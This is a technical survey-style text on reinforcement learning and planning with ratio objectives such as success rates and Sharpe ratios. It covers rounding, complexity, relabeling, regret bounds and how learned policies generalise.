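A planner that rounds after every step also accumulates errors. If each step uses 0.4 joules and the planner always rounds the total down to a whole joule, the stored total is still 0 after 100 steps, when the true total is 40. The planner can avoid this bias by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. It would round 0.4 up to 1 with probability 0.4 and down to 0 otherwise. In dynamic programming, this amounts to interpolating between the values stored for the two neighbouring totals, so the planner doesn't need random numbers.

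How fine does the rounding have to be? Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, answer this for a planner that knows the transition probabilities and rounds $\ell$ totals down after each step. Each total grows by at most 1 per step. Suppose that changing the final totals by less than $\delta$ altogether changes the objective by less than $\varepsilon$. Rounding to multiples of $\delta/(T\ell)$ then gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The spacing follows from the accumulation of errors. Each of $\ell$ totals loses at most one spacing in each of $T$ steps, so the combined loss is at most $\delta$. The running time grows in proportion to

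$$\left(\frac{\ell\,T^2}{\delta}\right)^{\ell},$$

which is exponential only in the number of totals. A ratio has two, so doubling the length of the run multiplies this bound by 16.

The theorem requires the same $\delta$ to work for all possible totals, and a ratio has no such $\delta$ near $D=0$. For example, raising the denominator from 0.001 to 0.002 halves the ratio. The designer can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum denominator. If $N\le D$ and every run ends with $D$ at least 10, the error formula gives $\delta\approx 10\,\varepsilon$. For an accuracy of 0.01 over 100 steps, the spacing is 0.0005, which allows about 20 billion pairs of totals. The theorem therefore guarantees that the table doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the run, but the table can still be too large to be practical.

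In experiments, Peng and colleagues used a spacing of 1, much coarser than the theorem requires. On a simulated taxi task with two queues of passengers to serve fairly, their planner averaged 7.56 when the objective was the square root of the product of the two totals, against 6.41 for the best alternative. But when the objective was the smaller of the two totals, it averaged 3.0 and a simpler method averaged 4.07. No method could beat an exact planner on the same task, so either the approximation or some difference in the test set-up lowered the planner's score. The calculation is easy to divide among processors, because all entries with the same number of steps remaining can be computed independently. A graphics processor ran it about 560 times as fast as an ordinary processor did.

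*Planning with General Objective Functions* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) considers deterministic systems and objectives that depend on the whole list of rewards. It proves that efficient approximate planning is possible under three conditions: the order of the rewards doesn't matter, slightly scaling the rewards changes the objective only slightly, and very small rewards hardly affect the objective. If any one of these conditions fails, the problem is intractable in the worst case.

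The general algorithm in *Planning with General Objective Functions* (NeurIPS 2020) rounds each reward to one of $m$ levels and considers every possible count of rewards at each level. For a horizon of $H$ steps, this gives about $H^m$ possibilities, which is polynomial in $H$, but the exponent can be very large. One NeurIPS referee estimated that a horizon of 20 and rounding parameters of 0.02 could require up to $20^{85}$ evaluations of the objective.

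Optimizing a ratio in a deterministic system doesn't require this algorithm. Each plan produces exactly one run, so its expected ratio equals its ratio of expected totals, and maximizing the linearized reward finds the best plan without running totals.

### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's written description. Large totals make planning slow by this measure, because a budget of one million takes only seven digits to write but allows a million different totals below it. Planning with a table of whole-number totals is called pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their number of digits.

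Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, examine whether a related problem, which they call the cost problem, can be solved any faster. Each step has a non-negative whole-number cost, and every policy reaches a target state with probability 1. The problem is to decide whether some policy makes the total cost satisfy a given condition, such as staying within a budget, with at least a given probability. The condition may be any combination of upper and lower limits on that total.

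| Process | Complexity of the cost problem |
|---|---|
| no choices, no loops | PP-complete |
| no choices, loops allowed | solvable in polynomial memory |
| choices, no loops | PSPACE-complete |
| choices and loops | EXP-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PP is a class of probability questions that contains NP, which includes many familiar scheduling and packing problems. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXP-complete problem.

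The PSPACE result uses take-or-skip choices like those in the jobs example. The agent and a random draw alternately determine whether the next number in a list is added, and the agent tries to reach an exact total. Its best choice can depend on the exact sum so far. Haase and Kiefer then extend the proof to a simple budget, where the agent only has to keep the total below a limit. For processes with loops, the EXP result relies on more complicated conditions, and their paper leaves open whether a simple budget is easier.

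They also prove that the cost-utility problem is EXP-complete. In this problem, the agent must gain at least a given utility without exceeding a given cost, and must do so with certainty. Like a ratio objective, the problem uses two totals, but it sets a separate limit on each instead of dividing one by the other.

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, consider the average reward among only those runs that reach a goal. An example is the average energy used by a system in the runs where it finishes all its jobs. Let $R$ be the total reward of a run, and let $G$ be 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The objective is

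$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid G=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,G]}{\mathbb{E}[G]} .$$

The expected reward given that the agent reaches the goal is a ratio of expected values. Its numerator is not an ordinary expected total, because a reward counts only if the agent later reaches the goal, so the agent has to track its reward so far. Deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE-complete if the process has no loops. Baier and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial-time algorithm for this decision problem that also handles loops.

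One of their examples shows what the agent has to remember. A coin toss first decides between two branches. On one, the agent collects $r$ points and reaches the goal. On the other, it can finish at the goal immediately or gamble repeatedly. Each gamble adds a point if it succeeds, but half the time it fails and the run never reaches the goal. An agent that plans to gamble $n$ times and then finish has a conditional average of

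$$r+\frac{n-r}{2^n+1},$$

which is highest at $n=r+2$. So the best number of gambles depends on $r$, the reward on a branch that the gambling agent can no longer reach.

At $r=10$, the agent should gamble 12 times, which gives a conditional average of about 10.0005. If it gambled forever, only runs on the other branch would reach the goal, and the average would be exactly 10. Counting to 12 gains only about 0.0005 over always gambling, so a simple policy can be almost as good as the optimal one even when the problem is hard to solve exactly.

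None of these theorems establishes how hard it is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[N/D]$. The cost problem is to compute the probability that one total meets a condition, whereas $\mathbb{E}[N/D]$ is the expected quotient of two totals. Even computing the probability of reaching a target ratio $c$ is a slightly different problem, because it depends on $N-cD$, which can fall as well as rise.

### Totals that no longer affect the choice

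Planning takes less computation when many totals lead to the same decision. In the cost problem, all totals above the largest limit satisfy the same conditions, so Haase and Kiefer combine them into one. For example, an agent with a budget of 50 can treat totals of 51 and 5,000 as the same.

Conditional averages have a similar cut-off, which Baier and colleagues call a saturation point. Above it, the agent should always maximize its chance of reaching the goal, because it already has too much reward to risk. In the gambling example, let $\lambda$ be the best conditional average, which is subtracted from the agent's reward when it reaches the goal. With $R$ points so far, finishing is worth $R-\lambda$, while gambling once and then finishing is worth half of $R+1-\lambda$. Finishing is at least as good once $R\ge\lambda+1$. Since $\lambda$ is slightly more than $r$, the agent should finish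 at $r+2$ points.

Even with a cut-off, the problem can be large. If $r=2^k$, writing $r$ takes only $k+1$ binary digits, but the agent has to count to $2^k+2$.

When the denominator is already large compared with what the rest of the run can add to it, an agent can plan approximately using only the current ratio $\rho=N/D$ instead of both running totals. If the rest of the run adds $m$ to the numerator and $e$ to the denominator, the ratio changes by $(m-\rho e)/(D+e)$, just as it does for a single step. When $e$ is small compared with $D$, the denominator of this expression is almost constant, so the agent can maximize the expected value of $m-\rho e$ instead. If $0\le m\le e$ and the rest of the run adds at most $E$ to the denominator, this lowers the expected ratio by at most $2E^2/D^2$. For an agent with 1,000 attempts behind it and at most 10 to go, the loss is at most 0.0002. The simplification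 isn't valid in the coin game, where the player may go on for any number of tosses.

### Solving one level at a time

Even when every total matters, the planner doesn't have to hold the whole table in memory. If the denominator never decreases, the value of a state with $D$ attempts depends only on states with $D$ or more attempts, so the planner can start with the largest $D$ and work down.

In the example with 1,000 original states and at most 100 attempts, each step adds 0 or 1 to $D$, so the planner needs to store only two neighbouring levels of $D$ at once. The two largest levels contain 201 pairs of running totals, which require 201,000 values across the original states, compared with 5.15 million for the full table. Steps that make no attempt stay within a level, and the planner solves each level as an ordinary decision process.

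*Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to problems with several budgets, such as time and energy. Each combination of remaining budgets is a "cost epoch" with its own slightly modified copy of the original process. The algorithm first solves the epochs whose budgets have run out, then uses their results to solve those with more left, without building the complete augmented process. It scales better than the full construction as budgets grow, but it can be slower for small budgets because it also solves states that no run can reach.

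Small errors in one epoch carry over to the next, so each epoch must be solved more accurately than the final answer needs to be. With two budgets of 100 units, keeping the overall error to at most 0.001 requires an error of no more than about 0.000005 in each epoch.

Working in levels saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of values the planner must calculate. The agent also needs the resulting policy, which can have as many entries as the full table. Sometimes the policy has a shorter description. In the coin game, the player needs only one number for each toss count, the smallest lead at which to stop, so 1,000 numbers replace about half a million decisions.

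## Learning when the state contains running totals

A planner that already knows the transition probabilities needs only more memory and computing time to handle running totals. An agent that learns by trial and error also needs experience, and the number of augmented states poorly predicts how much. A standard algorithm can need more than that number suggests, because most augmented states are rarely visited and a run's final score carries little information about any one decision. An algorithm that uses the known rule for updating the totals can learn from much less experience.

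### Most records are rare

Q-learning updates its value for an action in a state only when the agent takes that action there. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts per run, each with an even chance of success. There are 5,151 possible records of successes and attempts, and each run passes through 101 of them. Over 10,000 runs, the agent is expected to reach 50 successes in 100 attempts about 800 times, and 70 in 100 only 0.23 times. If the process has many original states, the visits to each record are also spread over those states.

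Learning little about rare records is partly harmless, because the agent seldom has to make decisions there. But the agent's policy affects which records are rare. A coin player who always stops at the first head never tosses again after getting one head in two tosses, so the player never learns that continuing is better in that case.

A terminal reward delays learning because basic Q-learning passes information back only one step per visit. If every entry starts at zero, the first run changes only the entry for the last step. The entry for the step before it changes only when a later run reaches the same state with the same totals, which can take a long time when records are rare. Updating the steps of a finished run in reverse order removes much of the delay, as does giving the difference reward at each step.

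### One score for every action in a run

Policy-gradient methods have a different problem. Lepel and Barakat derive a gradient for objectives that depend on a run's final total, in which every action in the run gets the same weight, computed from that total. The same argument for a ratio gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,N_t,D_t)\right],$$

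where $N_t$ and $D_t$ are the totals just before action $a_t$. After a run with 120 successes in 200 attempts, all 200 decisions get a weight of 0.6, including the ones that led to the 80 failures. Good decisions are more common in high-scoring runs, so the average over many runs does separate them from bad ones, but slowly. Working out which decisions deserve the credit is called credit assignment.

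The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the weight. Any number the agent could have computed before acting works, because subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Difference rewards supply such a baseline automatically. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so we can weight it by the later ones alone, which add up to the final ratio minus the running ratio when the agent acts.

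Whether this reduces the noise depends on how well the running ratio predicts the final one. If the earlier agent with 100 attempts has an even chance of success whatever it does, the true gradient is zero and the weights contribute only noise. The table gives the weights' typical size (root mean square) in this case under four baselines.

| Attempts so far | No baseline | Average final ratio, 0.5 | Running ratio | Best prediction from the record |
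|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

After two attempts, the running ratio is 0, 1/2 or 1 and poorly predicts the ratio after 100, so difference rewards are much noisier than a constant baseline. After 90 attempts, difference rewards are nearly as good as the best prediction. An agent can also learn to predict the final ratio from its state and totals, as many policy-gradient algorithms do. Once that prediction is accurate, terminal and difference rewards give identical weights, so the choice between them matters mostly early in training.

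The prediction is also hard to learn because the rewards differ greatly in size. When the running ratio is one half, one more success adds 0.167 to it after 2 attempts but only 0.0025 after 200, so the first reward is 67 times as large. If a neural network is trained to minimize squared error, an error 67 times as large adds about 4,500 times as much to the loss. The network may fit the early records well but miss the differences between actions later on.

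Those small differences can add up. Suppose an agent with a ratio of one half can accept tasks with a 60% chance of success. After 2 attempts, accepting one raises the expected ratio from 0.5 to 1.6/3, or 0.533. After 200 attempts, one such task adds only 0.0005, but a hundred of them raise the expected ratio to 160/300, which is also 0.533. A network that can't detect a gain of 0.0005 may turn down all hundred tasks.

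To even out the scale, the network can estimate $D\,(V-N/D)$, the expected future change in the ratio multiplied by the current denominator. For the 60% task, this is about 0.07 after 2 attempts and 0.10 after 200. The best action stays the same because $D$ and $N/D$ are the same for every action the agent compares. If $D$ can be close to zero, it needs a minimum value. Otherwise, a base station that sends 1 megabit with its first 0.001 joules starts with a ratio of 1,000 megabits per joule, and the next few steps have very large negative rewards.

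### Replaying one step for many records

Whether an attempt succeeds usually has nothing to do with the agent's record. An agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts that fails at a task has therefore also learned what would have happened with any other record. Relabeling turns that one observation into many updates:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the next state $s'$ and the amounts $n$ and $d$.
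2. The algorithm picks an imagined pair of totals, $\hat N$ and $\hat D$, and adds the observed amounts to get $\hat N+n$ and $\hat D+d$.
3. It computes the reward that the agent would have received with those totals.
4. It updates the entry for action $a$ in $(s,\hat N,\hat D)$, using that reward and the current estimate for $(s',\hat N+n,\hat D+d)$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for other imagined pairs, and the agent then continues the run with its real totals.

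With difference rewards, a single failure produces updates such as these.

| Record before the failure | Record after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 (real) | 9 out of 11 | −0.082 |
| 0 out of 1 (imagined) | 0 out of 2 | 0 |
| 5 out of 5 (imagined) | 5 out of 6 | −0.167 |
| 50 out of 100 (imagined) | 50 out of 101 | −0.005 |

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for learning tasks that involve counting. The agent is given a small machine with a few task stages and some counters, and it replays every observed step for every stage and every counter value. The paper proves that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy under its usual conditions, because the counters don't affect the probabilities of the environment's next state. The machine can test only whether a counter is zero, so it can't directly give a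 reward of $N/D$. The convergence argument doesn't depend on that restriction, though, and it also covers a finite table of running totals.

In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had to visit the letter A a random number of times, then B and C, and then D as many times as it had visited A. Over 40 trials, the agent with a counter needed fewer steps than agents with reward machines, an earlier design that has task stages but no counters. This is weak evidence for relabeling itself, because the earlier method also replayed steps for imagined stages. The reward-machine agents were slower because they had to learn a separate policy for each number of visits, while the agent with a counter used one policy for all of them.

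*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) applies the idea to fairness between several people, which also depends on what has happened so far. Its method, FairQCM, gives the agent a memory and generates imagined experience in which that memory holds different contents. The paper reports that the imagined experience speeds up learning, and it proves convergence properties for the tabular version.

Relabeling can mislead when the record affects the outcome. For example, if clients send harder tasks to an agent with a good record, a failure at 9 out of 10 is poor evidence of what would happen at 0 out of 1. The imagined totals must also be possible at that point in the run, or the algorithm wastes updates on records that never occur. Finally, all the updates from one step depend on the same random outcome, so ten unlucky failures at an easy task make the task look bad for every record, and only further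 attempts can correct the estimates.

The procedure also requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy might not have chosen. Q-learning works, but Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, does not, because an agent with 0 out of 1 might never have tried the task that the agent with 9 out of 10 attempted. Updating thousands of entries after every step also takes a lot of computation. Bester and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the counter values that have occurred and replaying only those. A neural network can train on a few imagined pairs per step.

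Another way to share experience is to learn what the rest of the run will add to each total. The agent needs the full distribution of these additions, not just their averages. Suppose a continuation adds one success, in either 1 attempt or 9 attempts with equal probability. For an agent with 0 out of 1, the expected final ratio is the average of 1/2 and 1/10, which is 0.3. Using the average of 5 attempts would give 1/6. With the full distribution, the agent can calculate the continuation's value for any record, for example about 0.72 for 9 out of 10. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates such distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine it with an accumulated sum in the state, which is necessary because the best continuation also depends on the record.

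### How much experience the totals require

The standard measure of learning speed is regret, which is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than an agent that follows the best policy from the start. An agent that doesn't know how the totals are updated has to explore each combination of state and totals as a separate state. If it knows the update rule, it only needs to estimate the transition probabilities of the original process, and it can pool data from all its visits to an original state, whatever the totals were.

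Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, work out how much this saves. Let $S$ be the number of original states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of a run, $T$ the total number of steps and $Q$ the number of stages in the reward machine. They compare two growth rates for the regret:

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{H\,Q\,S\,A\,T}}_{\text{ignoring the machine's structure}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{H\,S\,A\,T}}_{\text{using it}} .$$

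The first is the best that a standard algorithm can guarantee on the combined states. The second is the main term of the bound for their algorithm, in which $Q$ appears only inside a logarithm. Their algorithm estimates how likely each original state is to follow another and uses the machine's known rules to compute its next stage. Its incentive to explore depends only on uncertainty about the original process.

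A success rate fits this framework if the state shows when a run ends, because each pair of totals (successes and attempts) can serve as one stage of the machine. With at most 100 attempts there are 5,151 stages, which reduces the main term by a factor of $\sqrt{5151}$, or about 72, ignoring logarithms and constants.

The bound has other terms, which dominate until $T$ is at least $H^3S^3A^2$. For a process with 10 states, 2 actions and runs of 20 steps, that is 32 million steps, or 1.6 million runs. In practice the advantage seems to appear sooner. Lin and Zhang simulated a robot that fetches and delivers items in warehouses of 9, 16 and 25 squares, repeating each experiment 16 times and averaging the results. Their algorithm had lower regret than a standard algorithm run on the combined states, and the gap widened with the size of the warehouse. But a fetch-and-deliver task has only a few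 stages, so these experiments don't test the saving for a machine with thousands.

They also prove that an agent can explore before it knows the objective. The data it collects are enough to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward that depends on the history, provided that a planner can solve the resulting problem, which running totals make possible for a ratio. The number of exploratory runs grows in proportion to

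$$\frac{S^5A^3H^2G^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss and $G$ is the highest possible score, which is 1 for a success rate. The number of totals does not appear. A designer could therefore collect one set of data and use it to compare a plain success rate with a version that has pseudo-counts. The guarantee is far too cautious to plan by, though. For the same small process and a permitted loss of 0.1, the expression comes to 32 billion runs.

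Two results from 2026 follow the same principle. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that must keep a long-run average within a limit, and they add the accumulated violation to the agent's state. Over 32,000 steps, the length of their experiment, their rounding allows nearly 23 million values of this variable. Yet the regret bound doesn't depend on the number of values, and grows only with the square root of the number of steps $T$, apart from logarithms. The variable does add to the computing time, which grows as $T^{5/2}$.

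The proof requires the agent to know in advance how much each action adds to the violation, and a ratio would require the same for $n$ and $d$. Yu and colleagues also reward the agent for changes in a function of the accumulated total, much like a difference reward, and they choose a function with a bounded slope so that no single reward becomes too large. The slope of a ratio is unbounded near $D=0$, which is another reason to set a minimum denominator.

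*Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a process where the available actions change at random. Adding the set of available actions to the state makes the number of states exponentially large, but the regret bound depends only on the number of original states. This is because many augmented states share the same transition probabilities, which the agent needs to learn only once. Similarly, when running totals are added to the state, an action taken in a given original state has the same transition probabilities whatever the totals are.

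*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) also shows that using the structure of a reward machine lowers regret for long-run average reward. Peng and colleagues give a learning version of their planner. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states and actions. It is exponential only in the number of totals, like the planner's running time.

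These results concern tabular methods, or at least problems with a finite list of states that the agent can recognize. A neural network that receives the totals as inputs has no comparable guarantee, so the evidence for larger problems comes from experiments.

### The exact Sharpe ratio and an approximation

The experiment most relevant to ratio objectives is in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. It compares agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio with agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio, a per-step approximation that John Moody and Matthew Saffell used for trading systems.

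The approximation keeps moving averages of the return, $A$, and of the squared return, $B$, so the current ratio is $A/\sqrt{B-A^2}$. A new return $R$ changes the averages by $\eta(R-A)$ and $\eta(R^2-B)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets how quickly old returns fade. The reward is the rate at which the ratio changes as $\eta$ increases from zero:

$$\frac{B\,(R-A)-\tfrac12 A\,(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}} .$$

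With $A=2$ and $B=5$, the current ratio is 2, and the reward is highest for a return of $B/A=2.5$. A return of 8 gives a reward of −29. With $\eta=0.01$, the predicted fall in the ratio is $0.01 \times 29 = 0.29$, and the actual fall is 0.22. In the earlier example with returns of 1, 3 and 8, the last return has a weight of 1/3, so the predicted fall is 9.7, but the actual fall is only 0.64. The approximation is poor when each new return has a large weight. The rewards also don't add up to the Sharpe ratio of the whole period, because old returns lose weight over time.

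The exact method adds the Sharpe ratio's three running quantities to the state and uses the actual change in the ratio as the reward. The agents divided a portfolio each day among 11 S&P 500 sector indices, using data from 2006 to 2021. They observed recent returns and measures of volatility, and both groups trained with PPO. The experiment used ten overlapping five-year training periods and five sets of five agents.

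In the training years, agents using the exact method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33 (standard deviation 1.14 across sets), and agents using the approximation reached 10.51 (standard deviation 1.65). The learning settings had been tuned for the approximation in earlier work, so they didn't favour the exact method. But the extra state variables may account for part of the gain. The advantage disappeared in later years that the agents had not trained on, so the result is evidence of better optimization but doesn't show that the exact method leads to better investing.

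### Evidence from maximum speed and best states

The paper's other experiments use the same construction of extra state variables and difference rewards for objectives that are not ratios. In one, agents landed a simulated spacecraft in random wind, with a penalty for their highest speed during the descent. They achieved a better trade-off between speed and the other landing goals than agents penalized for their squared speed at every step.

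Other experiments rewarded the best state found during a run, which suits searches that may have to pass through worse states to reach better ones. On a small test problem with runs of ten steps, the researchers paused training at intervals and ran each fixed policy 1,000 times to measure the variance of the gradient. Early in training, the variance was significantly lower for the best-state objective than for the ordinary sum of rewards. The average gradients also pointed in different directions, so lower variance was not the only reason the best-state agents learned faster. In a harder task, simplifying diagrams of quantum processes in 20 steps, agents trained on the ordinary sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance.

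These gains may not extend to ratios. The best-state reward is never negative and doesn't depend on anything after the best point, whereas a ratio's difference reward changes sign constantly and is largest at the start, when it is least informative.

Best-state agents were slow to start learning when runs lasted many hundreds of steps. The paper suggests this is because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse, so its reward is zero for nearly the whole run. It proposes starting with short runs and lengthening them during training. A ratio's difference reward is rarely zero, so that cause may not apply, but short early runs could still help because they keep the rewards at a similar size.

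In one comparison on small grids with fixed rewards, agents with a larger state trained as fast as agents without one. All of them tried to maximize the lowest reward along their path. Some had the lowest reward so far in their state, and the others used Cui and Yu's method, which leaves the state unchanged. The agents with the extra variable did slightly better in the end. This was an easy case, though, with only one extra variable and grids at most five squares wide.

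### When the state is the whole preceding text

A language model that works through a series of tasks already has a very large state, the text so far. If that text includes the result of each task, it determines $N$ and $D$, so adding them gives the model no new information. A line such as "42 of 57 passed" can still save the model from counting, which is easy to get wrong over hundreds of tasks.

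The totals need a separate record if the text doesn't contain them. The text may omit how much energy the model's computation uses or whether its answer passed a hidden test, and software that shortens long conversations may delete early results. In these cases, two models with different records can receive the same text, and the preference reversals return.

Peng and colleagues suggest that agents with no other need for a full history could use a network that receives the current state and the accumulated rewards, instead of a sequence model that reads that history.

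For a language model that can already see its record, the main remaining difficulty is credit assignment. Under GRPO, if one response covers 200 tasks and the reward is the final success rate, a mistake in task 3 gets the same credit as the correct work in task 150. The group average that GRPO subtracts acts like the constant baseline in the earlier table. It works well for the first few tasks, but the success rate just before each task is a better baseline for the last few, because earlier tasks have already determined most of the final ratio.

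## Whether the learned policy carries over to new conditions

An agent that has learned to use its running totals may later work under conditions that its training didn't include. The reward $N/D$ is a formula, so it can be computed for any finished run with a positive denominator, whatever the run's length or setting. But the policy is learned from experience, so its choices are reliable only in situations that resemble those in training.

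| Change | What the reward $N/D$ still specifies correctly | What the learned policy may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | the score of the whole run | the totals exceed any in training, and familiar records may call for different choices |
| Different units | the order of all runs, because every ratio changes by the same factor | the inputs have unfamiliar sizes |
| Different starting record | the final ratio, if the designer wants the old record to count | the agent may never have practised from that record |
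| Changed environment | the score of each run in the new environment | the best action for the same state and totals may differ |

### Longer runs

If training runs ended at 100 attempts, a policy stored as a table has no entry for 60 successes in 120 attempts. A neural network produces an output for that record, but nothing in its training made the output sensible.

Longer runs can also change the right choice for a familiar record. The coin player with two heads in three tosses, for example, should stop only if time is short. Pardo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated one-legged robot, which they trained in runs of 300 steps with the time remaining as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued.

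If the robot's runs later last 600 steps, its input, the time remaining, is unfamiliar at first. Over the last 300 steps the input matches what it saw in training, so the robot can still jump at the right moment. A robot that received the time elapsed instead would probably jump at step 300 and fall. Running totals are like elapsed time in that they start at familiar values and later leave the trained range.

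Pardo and colleagues used the last state's estimated value whenever a time limit cut a run short. This let them train the robot in runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. But a hopping robot keeps returning to much the same positions, while a denominator that grows at every step never repeats a value. For a ratio objective, the method would correct the value at the cut, but the policy would still not have been trained on the larger totals that longer runs reach.

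### Inputs that still work in longer runs

How well a policy extrapolates depends on how the designer presents the totals. Suppose a coin player has learned to stop at 54–46 or better after 100 tosses, and applies the same cut-off after 1,000. The new cut-off is 504–496 if the player treats the old one as a lead of 8, but 540–460 if the player treats it as a share of 54%.

| Quantity | Cut-off learned at 100 tosses | First record at which the player stops after 1,000 tosses |
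|---|---|---|
| lead of heads over tails | 8 | 504–496 |
| fraction of heads | 0.54 | 540–460 |
| lead divided by $\sqrt{D}$ | 0.8 | 513–487 |
| best rule | | 514–486 |

A player who uses the lead alone stops far too early, while one who uses the fraction of heads hardly ever stops. Häggström and Wästlund's bound gives a player at 500–500 at most a 0.13% chance of ever reaching 54% heads. The scaled lead, which is the lead divided by the square root of the number of tosses, gives a stopping point that is off by one head. It works because chance fluctuations in the lead grow in proportion to that square root, so a scaled lead of 0.8 is about equally unusual in short and long games.

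We can check how constant the cut-off is against Häggström and Wästlund's published table.

| Record | Tosses | Best choice | Scaled lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–3 | 8 | stop | 0.707 |
| 6–4 | 10 | go on | 0.632 |
| 82–72 | 154 | stop | 0.806 |
| 83–73 | 156 | go on | 0.801 |

The cut-off is between 0.632 and 0.707 at around nine tosses and between 0.801 and 0.806 at around 155. It rises by roughly a fifth while the number of tosses grows more than fifteenfold, and it approaches 0.84 in very long games. A player who used 0.84 throughout would wrongly keep tossing at both 5–3 and 82–72. These mistakes make little difference, because stopping and continuing are worth nearly the same close to the boundary.

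Most of the drift comes from the half-step correction to the stopping boundary, which makes the cut-off in the scaled lead approximately

$$0.84-\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{D}} .$$

This is a straight line in $1/\sqrt{D}$, so a network that receives both the scaled lead and $1/\sqrt{D}$ has an easy rule to learn. Games of up to 100 tosses cover values of $1/\sqrt{D}$ from 1 down to 0.1, and all longer games fall between 0.1 and 0. Christensen and Fischer added a small term, $1/(7.9+4.5\sqrt[4]{D})$ in the unscaled lead, to the half-step correction. After rounding up, their formula gives the right threshold at all but three of the first 100,000 tosses. They fitted the term to those same tosses, so its accuracy doesn't test extrapolation, but it does show that a few numbers can describe the whole boundary.

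An agent that receives only the current ratio fails even within the trained range. It can't distinguish 6 heads and 4 tails from 9 heads and 6 tails, because both are 60% heads, but it should keep flipping in the first case and stop in the second.

The scaled lead also relies on the coin being fair. For tasks with a 70% chance of success, the corresponding input would be $(N-0.7D)/\sqrt{D}$, so the designer needs to know the chance of success to choose it.

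### New units and larger amounts

Measuring energy in kilojoules instead of joules multiplies every data-per-energy ratio by 1,000, which doesn't change the order of runs or the best policy. But a network trained on totals of around 500 joules now receives 0.5, and its output may be poor until someone converts the input back. The designer must also convert any fixed quantity in the objective, including the coefficient $\lambda$ in a linearized reward. For example, adding 1 to the denominator adds one joule in the old units but a thousand joules in the new ones.

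If every step adds ten times as much to both totals as before, each run keeps its old ratio, and dividing both totals by ten recovers the original decision problem exactly. Dividing by ten would be a mistake if the totals were about ten times as large because the run had ten times as many steps. Suppose each coin toss counted as ten. A record of 60 heads in 100 would then come from ten real tosses, and the player should go on, as at 6 heads and 4 tails. After 100 ordinary tosses with 60 heads, the player should stop. Since the totals are the same in both cases, the agent also needs the typical step size as an input.

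Dividing inputs by a limit is a simple way to keep them in a fixed range. Pardo and colleagues scaled the time remaining to run from −1 to 1. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) gave the agent a safety budget, a limit on the total cost of unsafe behaviour in a run. They added the remaining budget to the state and divided it by the initial budget, so that it started at 1. If the limit varies, this scaling can hide important differences. An agent with 5 units left out of 10 and one with 500 left out of 1,000 both receive 0.5, but only the second can take an action that uses 6 units without exceeding its budget.

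### Starting from another record

An agent may start with a record from earlier runs, such as 200 successes in 250 attempts. The Bellman equation defines a best choice for that record, but an agent that always started from zero may have learned nothing about it. In the coin game, a player who follows the best rule never sees 3–0, because the game ends at 1–0.

The usual remedy is to start training runs from random totals. The reward at the end is still $N/D$, with the starting totals included. Difference rewards lead to the same best choices because they add up to $N/D$ minus the starting ratio, which the agent can't change.

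Ávila Pires and colleagues found that random starting totals were essential when they trained agents on small grids. They also trained an agent to produce chosen scores in the video game Pong, using the discounted sum of points won minus points lost as the running total. A single agent could aim for different scores because its starting total represented how far it was from the target.

| Requested score | Average score achieved |
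|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

Training used starting totals from −9 to 9, so the request for 4 was well within the range. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent had too little experience useful for reaching high scores. Covering a range of totals is therefore not enough if most of the useful data come from one part of it. Random starts also gave little variety late in the runs, which lasted 375 steps, compared with 16 on the grids. The researchers also relabeled stored experience with new totals and could not reproduce these results without doing so.

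Random starts add to training time, and the designer has to choose their distribution. For a success rate, $N$ can't exceed $D$, so drawing the two totals independently would produce impossible records. If $D$ were drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000, only about 1% of runs would start with a denominator of 10 or less, where one attempt changes the ratio most. Giving each tenfold range of $D$ an equal share of runs makes these small denominators more common.

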